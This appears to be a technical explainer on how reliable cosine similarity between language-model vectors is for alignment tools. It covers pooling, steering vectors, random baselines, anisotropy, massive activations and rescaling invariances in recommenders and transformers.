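# Is cosine similarity in model representations a trustworthy basis for alignment tools?

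## What does cosine similarity measure, and where do alignment tools use it?

Cosine similarity is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. Language models turn text into vectors as they process it, so cosine similarity can compare two texts, or two internal states of a model, with little computation. People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, use it to pick training examples, delete duplicates, study the vectors that change a model's behaviour, reward good answers and watch for unsafe ones. How far they can rely on it depends on which vectors they compare and what they use the result to decide.

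### The arithmetic

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow from the origin to the point with those coordinates. To get the dot product of two vectors, multiply their matching coordinates and add up the results. A vector's length is the square root of its dot product with itself (this is Pythagoras). Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

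The vectors a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3) have a dot product of 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, and each has length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Stretching b tenfold, to (40, 30), raises the dot product to 240 and the length of b to 50, so the cosine stays at 0.96. The vector (−4, 3) is perpendicular to a and has a cosine of 0 with it, while (−3, −4) points the opposite way and has a cosine of −1.

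The cosine therefore ignores length. Projection, the length of one vector's component along a chosen direction, keeps some of that information. Dividing the dot product by the length of a alone gives b a projection of 24/5 = 4.8 onto the direction of a, and the stretched b a projection of 48. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) repeats the usual reason for discarding length, which is that it may reflect word frequency or a particular model's scaling rather than meaning. Discarding length is sensible for a search engine, but less obviously so when the strength of a signal matters as well as its direction.

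Cosine similarity is not linear in the angle between two vectors. A similarity of 0.99 corresponds to 8 degrees, 0.95 to 18 and 0.5 to 60. High similarity is also not transitive. If a and b have a similarity of 0.8, and so do b and c, the similarity between a and c can be as low as 0.28, because two angles of 37 degrees can add up to 74.

### How a text becomes a vector

A transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as a pair of additions. An attention block forms a weighted mixture from the vectors at the current and earlier positions, and adds it to the current token's vector. A feed-forward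 block then transforms that vector on its own and adds the result back in:

new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

A token's hidden state is its vector at a given layer (many papers say "activation"). After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the hidden state into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Each score is a dot product, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

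That procedure never computes the cosine between two texts' hidden states. Training adjusts the model until its hidden states yield good next-token predictions, and any match between their angles and human judgements of similarity is a by-product. There is still a partial argument for looking at direction. Modern transformers normalise a copy of the hidden state to a standard length before each block, so the block's input depends almost entirely on direction. But length still matters when the block's output is added to the original hidden state, because the same added vector turns a short state further than a long one.

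A model has a hidden state for every token at every layer, and comparing two whole texts takes one vector per text. Pooling is the step that collapses the many into one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, write it as a weighted sum of hidden states, and the common options are just different weights. Mean pooling gives all n tokens the weight 1/n. Last-token pooling puts all the weight on the final token. That is the usual choice for models that generate text from left to right, because in such models only the final token's state can draw on the whole text. (Older models such as BERT, whose attention runs in both directions, often use a special first token.)

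Last-token pooling has known weaknesses. *ReverseEOL* (2026) notes that in a model that hasn't been retrained for this use, the last hidden state is biased towards predicting the next token rather than representing the meaning of the input. Two unrelated texts that both stop just before a place name might therefore have similar vectors. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) reports that the quality of last-token vectors drops sharply as inputs get longer, because all the information from the early tokens has to reach a single position.

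*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on three open models and 17 concepts, such as toxicity and academic tone. It measured how well a linear classifier could detect each concept from the pooled vector, using the probability that the classifier ranks a passage with the concept above one without it (0.5 is chance). Last-token pooling averaged 0.764 and the best rule 0.780, but the gap was wider on moderately difficult concepts, between 0.042 and 0.113. Because a classifier can put all its weight on one useful direction while cosine similarity depends on every coordinate, these results show how much information a pooling rule preserves, but not how much of it cosine similarity would recover.

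The other route is to train a model for comparison. An encoder is any model that turns a text into a vector, and a text embedding is one vector that stands for a whole text, usually from an encoder trained to compare texts. Zhang and colleagues describe the standard recipe, contrastive learning. Each training step takes a text x, a text y⁺ that belongs with it, and several texts y⁻ that do not, and lowers this loss:

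loss = −log [ exp(s(x, y⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(x, y⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(x, y⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here s is the similarity score, normally the cosine or the dot product, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences between scores. Training raises the matching pair's score relative to the others. When s is the cosine, training has shaped the same number that a tool will later compute, so the measure is best suited to trained text embeddings. But the training pairs determine what counts as "similar". Training on questions and their answers produces a different relation from training on sentences and their paraphrases, and an encoder may have learned either or a blend.

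### How a difference becomes a direction

Alignment researchers also compare vectors that do not stand for any text. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, start from a multiple-choice question. They append the answer letter that shows a certain behaviour, such as sycophancy, and record the hidden state at that letter. Then they do the same with the opposite answer and subtract. The average of these differences over many questions is a steering vector:

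v = average of [ h(question, matching answer) − h(question, opposite answer) ]

Adding a multiple of v to the hidden states while the model generates text makes the behaviour more frequent, and subtracting one makes it less frequent.

The subtraction removes any component m that the two hidden states share, because (x + m) − (y + m) = x − y. The mean vector shared by all representations at a layer can therefore inflate the cosine between two raw hidden states, but it drops out of each difference. Anything that differs within the pair remains, including the letter that ends each prompt, A or B. Panickssery and colleagues found that the hidden states could always be separated by letter. This letter difference averages out only if A and B alternate as the matching answer.

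### What unrelated vectors score

A cosine of 0.1 is hard to interpret without knowing the typical cosine between unrelated vectors. The simplest baseline uses random vectors spread evenly over all directions in d dimensions. If one vector lies along the first axis, its cosine with a random vector of length 1 is the random vector's first coordinate. This coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the cosine averages 0. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√d.

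In two dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 0.71, so it could fall almost anywhere between −1 and 1. At 768 dimensions, a common size for text embeddings, the standard deviation is 0.036, and *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) calculates that over 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine within 0.108 of zero. At 4,096 dimensions, the width of the hidden states in many models with seven or eight billion parameters, the standard deviation is 0.016.

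This holds for one pair picked at random, but not necessarily for the closest match a tool finds by searching many pairs. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) proves that nearly all pairs of random vectors in high dimensions are close to 90 degrees apart, and also derives how the smallest and largest angles behave. By its formula, the closest pair among a million vectors with uniformly random directions in 4,096 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.11, which is seven standard deviations above zero, even though the two vectors are unrelated.

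Real representations are not evenly spread, either. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* that hidden states in many transformers have average cosines well above zero. Even centred vectors may effectively use far fewer dimensions than they have coordinates. If they fill only 100 dimensions evenly, the standard deviation of their cosines is 0.1, whatever the nominal width. Since 1/√d is only the lowest noise level to expect, a careful user measures the real level on the same model and layer. For raw hidden states or text embeddings, they can do this by computing cosines between randomly chosen texts.

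*Relevance Supervision* tests whether the differences between embeddings of human-written passages and their machine-written versions share a consistent direction. It takes the difference within each pair, then randomly flips the signs of these differences, repeating the process 1,000 times. The flips preserve the length of each difference and the unevenness of the space, but remove any consistent direction from human to machine text. If the real differences agree with each other more than the flipped ones do, the geometry of the space alone does not explain the agreement.

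### Three demands on the number

Tools put the cosine to work in ways that require different things of it.

Ranking requires the least of cosine similarity, because finding the ten training examples closest to a query depends only on the order of the scores. If every unrelated pair scored between 0.80 and 0.85 and every related pair between 0.86 and 0.95, the ranking would be perfect, even though unrelated pairs scored high. A ranking can become unreliable when neighbouring scores are close. Lopez Fune points out that a small disturbance, such as splitting the document differently, can swap the top two candidates if it shifts their scores by more than the gap between them. In Lopez Fune's simulations, these gaps shrink as the number of dimensions increases, but the data were synthetic and had no meaning for a ranking to recover.

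A fixed threshold requires stable values. In the made-up case above, a rule that treats everything over 0.8 as related would accept every pair. A threshold that works for one encoder, layer or kind of text may fail on another. Contrastive training does not guarantee stable values, because adding the same constant to every score in the formula above leaves the loss unchanged. *Relevance Supervision* derives the more general result that the best possible scoring function is fixed only up to an added term, which can differ from query to query. Cosines can shift less because they must stay between −1 and 1, but this kind of training still rewards correct order within a query and gives little reason for 0.7 to mean the same thing across queries.

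The most demanding use of cosine similarity is to support a claim about what the model represents, for instance that two directions with a low cosine stand for different concepts. This requires evidence that angle is related to function, which neither a good ranking nor a well-chosen threshold provides. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where cosine was useful for prediction but did not support this kind of claim. Agreement among the individual hidden-state differences, measured by cosine, helped predict which of 36 behaviours would be easy to steer. Yet steering vectors built for the same behaviour from different styles of prompt performed about equally well, even though their cosines with one another ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

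### Five uses

The uses differ both in the vectors they compare and in what they demand of the result.

- In data selection, a developer ranks candidate training examples by their similarity to a small set of wanted (or unwanted) ones, comparing text embeddings or pooled hidden states.
- In deduplication, a program deletes one of two texts when the cosine between their text embeddings passes a threshold.
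- In steering research, people compare differences of hidden states, both to predict whether a steering vector will work and to argue that two behaviours share a direction or have separate ones.
- In rewards, the cosine between the text embeddings of a model's answer and a reference answer becomes the score that training pushes up, and some training objectives apply the same idea to hidden states directly.
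- In monitors, a program raises an alarm when a raw hidden state lines up too closely with a stored direction, which is often itself a difference of hidden states, or when a prompt's text embedding comes too close to those of known attacks.

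## Why do unrelated texts often get high cosine similarity?

Hidden states are spread unevenly around the origin, so two unrelated texts can produce vectors that point in much the same direction. This unevenness is called anisotropy. It covers two distortions that affect cosine similarity differently, though papers often describe them together as a narrow cone. The first is a common offset, a large vector shared by all the representations, which raises every cosine. The second is unequal variance, where a few directions hold most of the variation. This doesn't change the average cosine, but it makes individual cosines vary widely.

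### A common offset raises every score

Write each hidden state as h = m + x, where m is the common offset and x is the part particular to one text. Suppose that every x has length 1 and is perpendicular to m, and that m has length 3, so that its squared length is nine times that of x. The dot product of two hidden states is then

h₁ · h₂ = m · m + x₁ · x₂ = 9 + x₁ · x₂

because the perpendicular terms drop out. Each hidden state has a squared length of 9 + 1 = 10. If c is the cosine between the two individual parts, then

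cos(h₁, h₂) = (9 + c) / 10 = 0.9 + 0.1c

Unrelated texts, whose individual parts have a cosine similarity near 0, score about 0.9. Two texts whose individual parts are exact opposites still score 0.8, so all pairs of texts score between 0.8 and 1.

This squeeze preserves the ranking if all the individual parts have the same length, but unequal lengths can change it. With the query's individual part still at length 1, an unrelated candidate whose individual part has length 0.5 gets a cosine of 9/√(10 × 9.25), or 0.94. A related candidate, with c = 0.3 and an individual part of length 2, gets only 9.6/√(10 × 13), or 0.84. The unrelated text scores higher because its individual part is shorter, which keeps its vector closer to the direction of the offset.

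One can detect an offset by averaging the cosine over random pairs, or by dividing the length of the mean vector by the average vector length. If all the vectors had the same length, the average cosine would be exactly the square of that ratio. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) reports both measures for mean-pooled hidden states of program code. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the ratio ranged from 0.92 to 0.97 across layers, so its square ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. The average cosine over random pairs ranged from 0.84 to 0.95. In CodeLlama, the average cosine ranged from 0.74 to 0.97 across layers.

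Mean pooling increases the effect of a shared offset m on cosine similarity. Averaging n tokens leaves m intact, while the tokens' individual parts partly cancel. If those parts are independent, the squared length of their average shrinks to 1/n of a single token's. A baseline similarity of 0.5 between single tokens then becomes 0.9 for texts of nine tokens and 0.99 for texts of 99. Real tokens in a text are not independent, so the effect is weaker in practice, but it is one reason text length can affect similarity scores. Diera and colleagues compared code in 11 programming languages with English problem descriptions and found that a language's similarity to English correlated with the average length of its programs. The rank correlation reached 0.96 in absolute value in one layer of Qwen2.5-Coder. To compare the languages themselves, they had to use only programs of 200 to 800 characters.

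### Unequal variance makes random scores swing

After centring, which subtracts m, the remaining vectors may still vary much more in some directions than in others. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances along the principal directions, a set of perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary without correlation. The participation ratio counts how many of these directions the vectors effectively use:

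PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

When d directions share the variance equally, PR equals d, and when one direction holds all of it, PR equals 1. For two independent centred vectors x and y, the square of x · y averages Σλ², and the squared length of each averages Σλ. The typical size of their cosine is therefore roughly

√(Σλ²) / Σλ = 1/√PR

Take 1,000 dimensions, with half the variance in a single direction. Scale the total variance to 1. The dominant direction contributes 0.5² = 0.25 to Σλ² and the other 999 contribute next to nothing, so PR is about 4 and the typical random cosine is about 0.5. With an even spread it would be 0.03. The average is still zero, because half the pairs lie on the same side along the dominant direction and score near 0.5, while the other half score near −0.5. (The formula assumes vectors of similar length. If the dominant coordinate follows a bell curve, a direct calculation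 gives 0.34, still ten times the even-spread figure.)

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports a case with almost no offset. It compares the vectors that neighbouring layers of a Llama model add to the hidden states of different tokens. The cosines averaged −0.004, but their standard deviation was 0.033, twice the 0.016 that the textbook baseline of an even spread over 4,096 dimensions would give. A cosine of −0.1 was therefore about three standard deviations from the mean, rather than about six.

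Both distortions affect raw hidden states. Subtracting one hidden state from another removes the offset but not the unequal variance, so two unrelated steering vectors computed this way can still have a cosine well away from zero. How much the distortions affect trained text embeddings depends on the training. A large offset narrows the gap in cosine between matching and non-matching pairs (tenfold in the example above). Shrinking the offset can therefore lower a contrastive loss, but training may not remove it entirely.

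### From a cone to a few coordinates

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) set the pattern for measuring anisotropy. For each layer of BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older recurrent network, Ethayarajh drew 1,000 random word occurrences from a collection of sentences and averaged the cosines between them. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the twelfth and last layer. Only ELMo's input layer, which ignores context, had vectors spread evenly across directions. Ethayarajh subtracted this baseline from every other measurement because a cosine is hard to interpret without it. If random words average 0.99, two uses of the same word that score 0.95 are less similar than a typical random pair.

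The vectors are less confined to a narrow cone than their high average cosine suggests, because a few coordinates can produce most of that average. A cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. If the 768 coordinates had contributed equally, each would have supplied 0.13% of the average cosine. In layer 11 of XLNet, one coordinate supplied 99.6% of an average of 0.98. In layer 11 of BERT, one coordinate supplied 88% of an average of 0.51, and in GPT-2's last layer, three coordinates together supplied 97% of an average of 0.89. In Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, the largest coordinate supplied only 3%.

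A coordinate with a large constant value would only add an offset to the cosine scores, and the differences between scores would still come from the other 767 coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by deleting the top coordinates and checking how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. After they deleted one coordinate from BERT's layer 11, the new scores explained 5% of the variance in the original ones. In GPT-2's last layer, the new scores explained 82% of the variance after one deletion and 23% after three. So the same few coordinates had both a large mean and a large variance.

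These coordinates affected cosine similarity much more than they affected the models' predictions. When Timkey and van Schijndel set the dominant coordinates of the final layer to zero, the word predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed. The difference between the two effects was smaller in BERT. The dominant coordinates also responded to two mundane features of the input, full stops and the first position. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in first position had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere.

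### Massive activations in current models

Current models have a more extreme version of the same thing. Massive activations are values, often several orders of magnitude above the usual scale, in a few coordinates of the hidden states of a few tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them through models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. One or two early blocks add the large values, which stay unchanged through the middle of the network until late blocks cancel them by adding matching values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks, block 4 adds the values and block 62 cancels them. Anyone who takes hidden states from a middle layer will therefore encounter them.

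According to Sun and colleagues, the feed-forward block that produces the spike acts as a quadratic amplifier. For each affected coordinate k, its output is approximately

output_k ≈ λ_k (s · h)²

where h is the token's normalised hidden state and s is a direction that all the affected coordinates nearly share. A token twice as well aligned with s gets a spike four times as large, and because s is shared, the coordinates spike together in nearly fixed proportions. Different spike tokens end up with nearly the same vector. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise finds that the spikes appear abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. The mechanism is still in some dispute. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an explanation from earlier in the year covers only a small number of models, and traces the spike to a single input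 coordinate that crosses a threshold.

The tokens with very large hidden states carry little meaning, but they can still dominate a pooled vector. They tend to be the same tokens that attract outsized attention, which *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists as including the first token, punctuation, line breaks and words such as "the" and "of". Suppose a text has 20 tokens and the first one's hidden state has length 100, while the others have length 1. Even if the other 19 all point in the same direction, their sum has length only 19. If two texts share the same first vector, and the sums of their other vectors are perpendicular to it and to each other, their cosine similarity is 10,000/(10,000 + 361), or about 0.97.

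Spike tokens can also distort an estimate of the common offset. If one token in 100 has a vector 1,000 times the normal length, it adds a vector of ten normal lengths to the mean. Subtracting that mean gives the ordinary tokens a new shared offset, so the average cosine between them becomes about 0.99.

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured both distortions in 21 open models. For each model, they chose the layer where representations of different languages overlap most, then recorded the average cosine similarity between random pairs and the number of principal directions needed to capture 98% of the variance.

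| Model | Average random cosine | Directions holding 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B have the same average cosine similarity between hidden states. But if we subtracted the mean from each model's hidden states, OPT's would vary in thousands of directions, while Qwen3's would still vary almost entirely in two. Massive activations may partly explain why Qwen3's variance is so concentrated, since a few very large vectors can dominate the variance without much affecting the cosine similarity between ordinary tokens.

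The two dominant directions also revealed little about a text's language. Holmström and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify which of ten languages a hidden state came from. In the affected layers of Qwen3, SmolLM3 and BLOOM-7.1B, classifiers given only the dominant directions did no better than chance, while classifiers given only the rest of the hidden state were 96% to 99% accurate. The dominant directions don't seem to hurt the models' performance. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 had the most extreme geometry and were also the best at transferring what they had learned in English to other languages.

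A high baseline doesn't always ruin a ranking. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) averaged the token vectors within each sentence for 1,500 sentence pairs, using RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. The average cosine between paired sentences was 0.984, so a threshold of 0.9 would have been useless. Sorting the pairs by cosine still worked tolerably well, with a rank correlation of 0.65 with human ratings of similarity. The high baseline is about what averaging predicts. Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine of 0.745 between single tokens in RoBERTa's last layer, and averaging 20 independent tokens per sentence would raise that to 0.983. The two studies used different texts, so the close match is partly luck.

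### Rare tokens, the optimiser or attention?

The oldest explanation is based on the training loss. Each token's score is the dot product of its vector with the last hidden state h. Under cross-entropy loss, a step of plain gradient descent moves the correct token's vector in the direction of h, in proportion to 1 − p, and every other token's vector in the opposite direction, in proportion to p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A rare token is almost never the correct one, so nearly all of its updates push its vector away from the current h. Researchers call this the common enemy effect and argue that it makes the vectors of rare tokens drift together in one direction.

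*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) points out that this argument has a gap, because the pushes cancel out. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is correct, their vectors move by +0.5h, −0.3h and −0.2h, so the mean doesn't change. The mean moves only because most developers train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of that parameter's gradients. Rare tokens have small gradients, so Adam enlarges their updates. If the third token's updates grow tenfold relative to the others, the three movements add up to −1.8h instead of zero.

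Giving all token vectors the same divisor removed most of the offset. In models of 125 to 760 million parameters, it cut the length of the mean token vector from 63–82% of the average vector's length to 1–3%. The correlation between cosines and human ratings of word similarity rose from at most 0.16 to at least 0.55. Because this was an intervention, it is strong evidence that unequal divisors cause the offset, but only for the vectors in the vocabulary table. Hidden states further up the network could have an offset for other reasons.

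Godey and colleagues argue that self-attention gives unrelated inputs high cosine similarity, even without rare words. They found that transformers that read characters or bytes, which have no rare words in their vocabulary, had average cosines at least as high as ordinary models. Transformers for speech had average cosines of 0.2 or more in every layer, whereas most convolutional image networks, which lack attention, had vectors spread almost evenly across directions. As BERT models trained, the vectors that attention compares, called queries and keys, drifted along shared directions. This made their dot products larger and let attention focus more sharply on particular tokens. On this account, sharp focus is useful to the model, and high cosine similarity is a side effect.

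Attention can't be the whole story, though. One of the transformers for images that Godey and colleagues tested was nearly even, and ELMo, which Ethayarajh found to be anisotropic above its input layer, has no self-attention at all. Neither does Mamba, a recent recurrent design. In a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, Wagh and Singh found that the raw internal states of unrelated sentences had average cosines above 0.999, which they attribute to weights that write all new information in roughly the same direction. (Their figures for Mamba's averaged token outputs conflict, at 0.997 in one test and 0.45 in another, so only the raw-state result is clear.)

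No simple rule explains the differences between similar transformers either. BERT, which uses attention in both directions, spreads its vectors more evenly than GPT-2, which attends only to earlier tokens. But in *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), enabling attention in both directions in a small Llama model raised the average cosine at every layer. Training text also matters. *Meaning at the Planck scale?* (2024) reports an average slightly above 0.2 for BERT on physics papers and just below 0.1 for Astro-HEP-BERT, a version for astrophysics and high-energy physics.

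These accounts mostly concern the offset. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) address the unequal variance. They treat the vectors for related meanings as lying on a curved surface, and argue that training mostly strengthens the few directions that run along it. They extracted leading directions from models' activations during training and found that the gradients were more concentrated in these directions than in control sets of the same size. They add that the unequal variance may be useful compression rather than a flaw.

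The high similarity probably has several causes that add up, with the optimiser shifting the token vectors and the later layers adding their own offsets. Tool builders therefore can't avoid the problem by choosing a different architecture, and they can't infer much about one model's baseline similarity from another's.

### More even within clusters

One explanation for why the models work so well despite this lopsided geometry is that the unevenness is mostly global. *Shrink the longest* (2025) cites the finding that hidden states fall into clusters, and that the vectors within a cluster spread much more evenly around the cluster's own centre. *The Shape of Learning* (2023) connects this to a large test of methods for evening out the space, which found no statistically significant gain on practical tasks. If the vectors within clusters were already spread fairly evenly, these methods had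 little to correct.

This is a good defence of the models, but it only partly justifies using cosine similarity. Raw cosines measure angles from the origin rather than from a cluster's centre, so the offset and the cluster's centre both still inflate the score. The ranking within a cluster stays the same when the individual parts have similar lengths. But a threshold becomes unreliable, because two texts that share only a cluster, such as being computer code or being in French, start from a higher baseline than two texts from different clusters. A perfectly even space is also the wrong goal, since vectors that form clusters cannot be evenly spread.

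### Frequent words score too low

Some distortions push scores down. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, took 5,423 pairs of sentences that share a word, with expert judgements of whether the word means the same thing in both. They computed the cosine between BERT's vectors for the two uses and counted anything above 0.8, the threshold that best fitted the judgements overall, as "same meaning". In the tenth of the pairs with the most frequent words, the experts judged 54% to have the same meaning, while the cosine rule classified 25% that way.

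More frequent words had lower cosines even when they had the same meaning in both sentences. The trend held after Zhou and colleagues controlled for the number of dictionary senses, the part of speech and whether the word had the same form in both sentences, so the effect is not only due to common words having more senses. It also appeared between different words in a second dataset, after they controlled for human similarity ratings.

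"Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity for High Frequency Words" traces the low cosine similarity between frequent words and other words to how widely a frequent word's vectors spread. For each of 39,621 words, the paper takes BERT's vectors from ten sentences and finds the smallest ball that contains all ten. The ball's radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. The paper then shows, in two dimensions, that if a ball grows while still touching the vector of a comparison word, it covers a wider range of angles, and a smaller share of its points falls within any fixed angle of that vector. This argument doesn't explain why two uses of the same frequent word also have low similarity.

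One possible reason is that the offset raises cosine similarity less when the individual parts are longer. Suppose the offset has a squared length of 9 and the individual parts of two uses of a word have a cosine of 0.5. If those parts have a squared length of 1, the uses score 9.5/10, or 0.95. If they have a squared length of 4, as they might for a common word that appears in many contexts, the uses score 11/13, or 0.85, even though the cosine between their individual parts is still 0.5.

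Frequency had a different effect in older methods that gave each word a fixed vector. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) describes how words of similar frequency lay closer together than their meanings warranted. In BERT, a fixed threshold misses more true matches among common words than among rare ones, and adjusting for frequency barely helps. When Zhou and colleagues added frequency to a linear model that predicted human ratings from cosines, the variance explained rose from 44.3% to 44.6%.

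## Can cosine similarity change while a model's outputs stay the same?

Cosine similarity can change while a model's outputs stay the same. When training depends only on the dot products between two sets of vectors, such as those for users and films, it can leave the angles within each set undetermined. Two solutions with exactly the same predictions may then give the same pair of films cosines of 0 and 0.98. Language models share part of this problem, and how much depends on where in the network the vectors come from.

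### A recommender with undecided angles

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied matrix factorisation, a standard method for recommending films or products. It starts from a table X that records which users chose which items, and learns two matrices, A and B. Each row of B is an item's vector, each row of XA is a user's vector, and the dot product of the two predicts how much the user wants the item. Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on large values. Steck and colleagues compare two common penalties:

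first objective: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

second objective: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all the entries in a matrix, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

The first objective depends on A and B only through their product ABᵀ. If you triple every item's first coordinate and divide every user's first coordinate by three, the product and the loss stay the same. The objective therefore doesn't favor one scaling of a coordinate over another.

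A recommender might represent two films as (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0, and a user as (1, 2), whose predicted interest in them is 3 and −1. Multiplying the films' first coordinate by 3 and dividing their second by 3 gives (3, 1/3) and (3, −1/3). Their dot product is now 8.89 and each has a squared length of 9.11, so their cosine is 0.98. If the user is rescaled the opposite way, to (1/3, 6), the predictions are still 1 + 2 = 3 and 1 − 2 = −1. The recommender would show the same films in the same order, but a "similar films" feature based on cosine would now treat two unrelated films as near-duplicates. Switching to the plain dot product wouldn't help, because the predictions determine only the products between users and films, and the dot product between the two films has also risen, from 0 to 8.89.

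The second objective penalises the user and item vectors separately. In the example, rescaling raises the sum of squares from 9 to 54, so the two versions receive different penalties. Steck and colleagues show that this objective has a unique solution up to rotation, which doesn't affect cosines, but they leave open whether that solution gives good similarities. Developers still have reason to use the first objective. In linear models it is equivalent to randomly hiding some of the inputs during training, and in earlier experiments it predicted unseen data better than the second.

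In the most extreme case, the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items, and one permitted rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five known clusters, using vectors with 50 coordinates. Three rescalings they considered reasonable, and the unique solution of the second objective, gave visibly different patterns of item similarity. These results show how much the cosines can vary, but not how often real training produces misleading ones.

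### Normalising during training

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the result but attributes it to the objective. Cosine similarity is unaffected by rotation and uniform scaling, whereas the first objective is also unaffected by scaling each coordinate separately. Bouhsine proposes holding every item vector at length 1 throughout training, which rules out any rescaling that changes the lengths. Normalising after training doesn't help because cosine similarity already divides by length, so (3, 1/3) and (3, −1/3) still score 0.98.

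The advice is sound, but the proof has a gap. Suppose a rescaling multiplies coordinate i by sᵢ. To keep an item b at length 1, it must satisfy

Σᵢ (sᵢ² − 1) bᵢ² = 0

Bouhsine's conclusion that every item must have a zero in any coordinate where sᵢ differs from 1 overlooks the possibility that positive and negative terms cancel. For example, multiplying the coordinates of the items (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 by √1.5 and √0.5 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). Both items still have length 1, but their cosine rises from 0 to 0.5. If the users' coordinates are divided by the same factors, every prediction stays the same.

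The proof works if the items' lists of squared coordinates span all k dimensions. The condition above gives one linear equation per item, and the only solution is then sᵢ² = 1 for every i. The counterexample doesn't meet this requirement because both items have the same list, ½ and ½. A real catalogue with many more items than dimensions would almost always meet it. But the first objective permits any invertible linear map, not only a rescaling of coordinates, and ruling out everything except rotations takes k(k + 1)/2 items in general position. For 50 dimensions that is 1,275 items, so even a normalised version of the Netflix-style simulation, with its 1,000 items, would have allowed some maps other than rotations.

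Trained text embeddings usually avoid the problem for a simpler reason. When one encoder handles both texts and the loss uses their cosine, changing the cosines between training texts generally changes the loss. In models with separate encoders, training constrains some cosines only indirectly. CLIP, which matches pictures to captions, trains the cosine between a picture and a caption, but not the cosine between two captions. Normalisation restricts the cosine between captions only through the argument about varied items, though CLIP has enough training data to meet that argument's condition.

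### What the layers of a transformer rule out

A language model's output layer looks very much like the recommender, with the last hidden state h as the user and each token's unembedding vector u as an item. For any invertible matrix A,

(A⁻ᵀh) · (Au) = hᵀA⁻¹Au = h · u

where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, notes a further freedom, which is to add the same vector c to every unembedding. This raises all the scores by h · c, and the softmax function ignores a change common to all scores. The earlier example therefore carries over unchanged. The next-token probabilities are the same, but the angles between tokens, and between hidden states, are different.

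The rest of the network removes most of this freedom. Leaving normalisation aside for a moment, a feed-forward block reads a hidden state x through one matrix, applies a nonlinear function σ, and writes the result back through another matrix:

x + W_out σ(W_in x)

*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) examines the effect of rotating every hidden state x by a matrix Q. If W_in is replaced with W_in Qᵀ and W_out with Q W_out, the nonlinear function still receives W_in QᵀQx = W_in x, and the block writes a rotated version of its old output. With this change in every layer, the whole model computes the same function with rotated hidden states. Without normalisation, any invertible matrix would also work.

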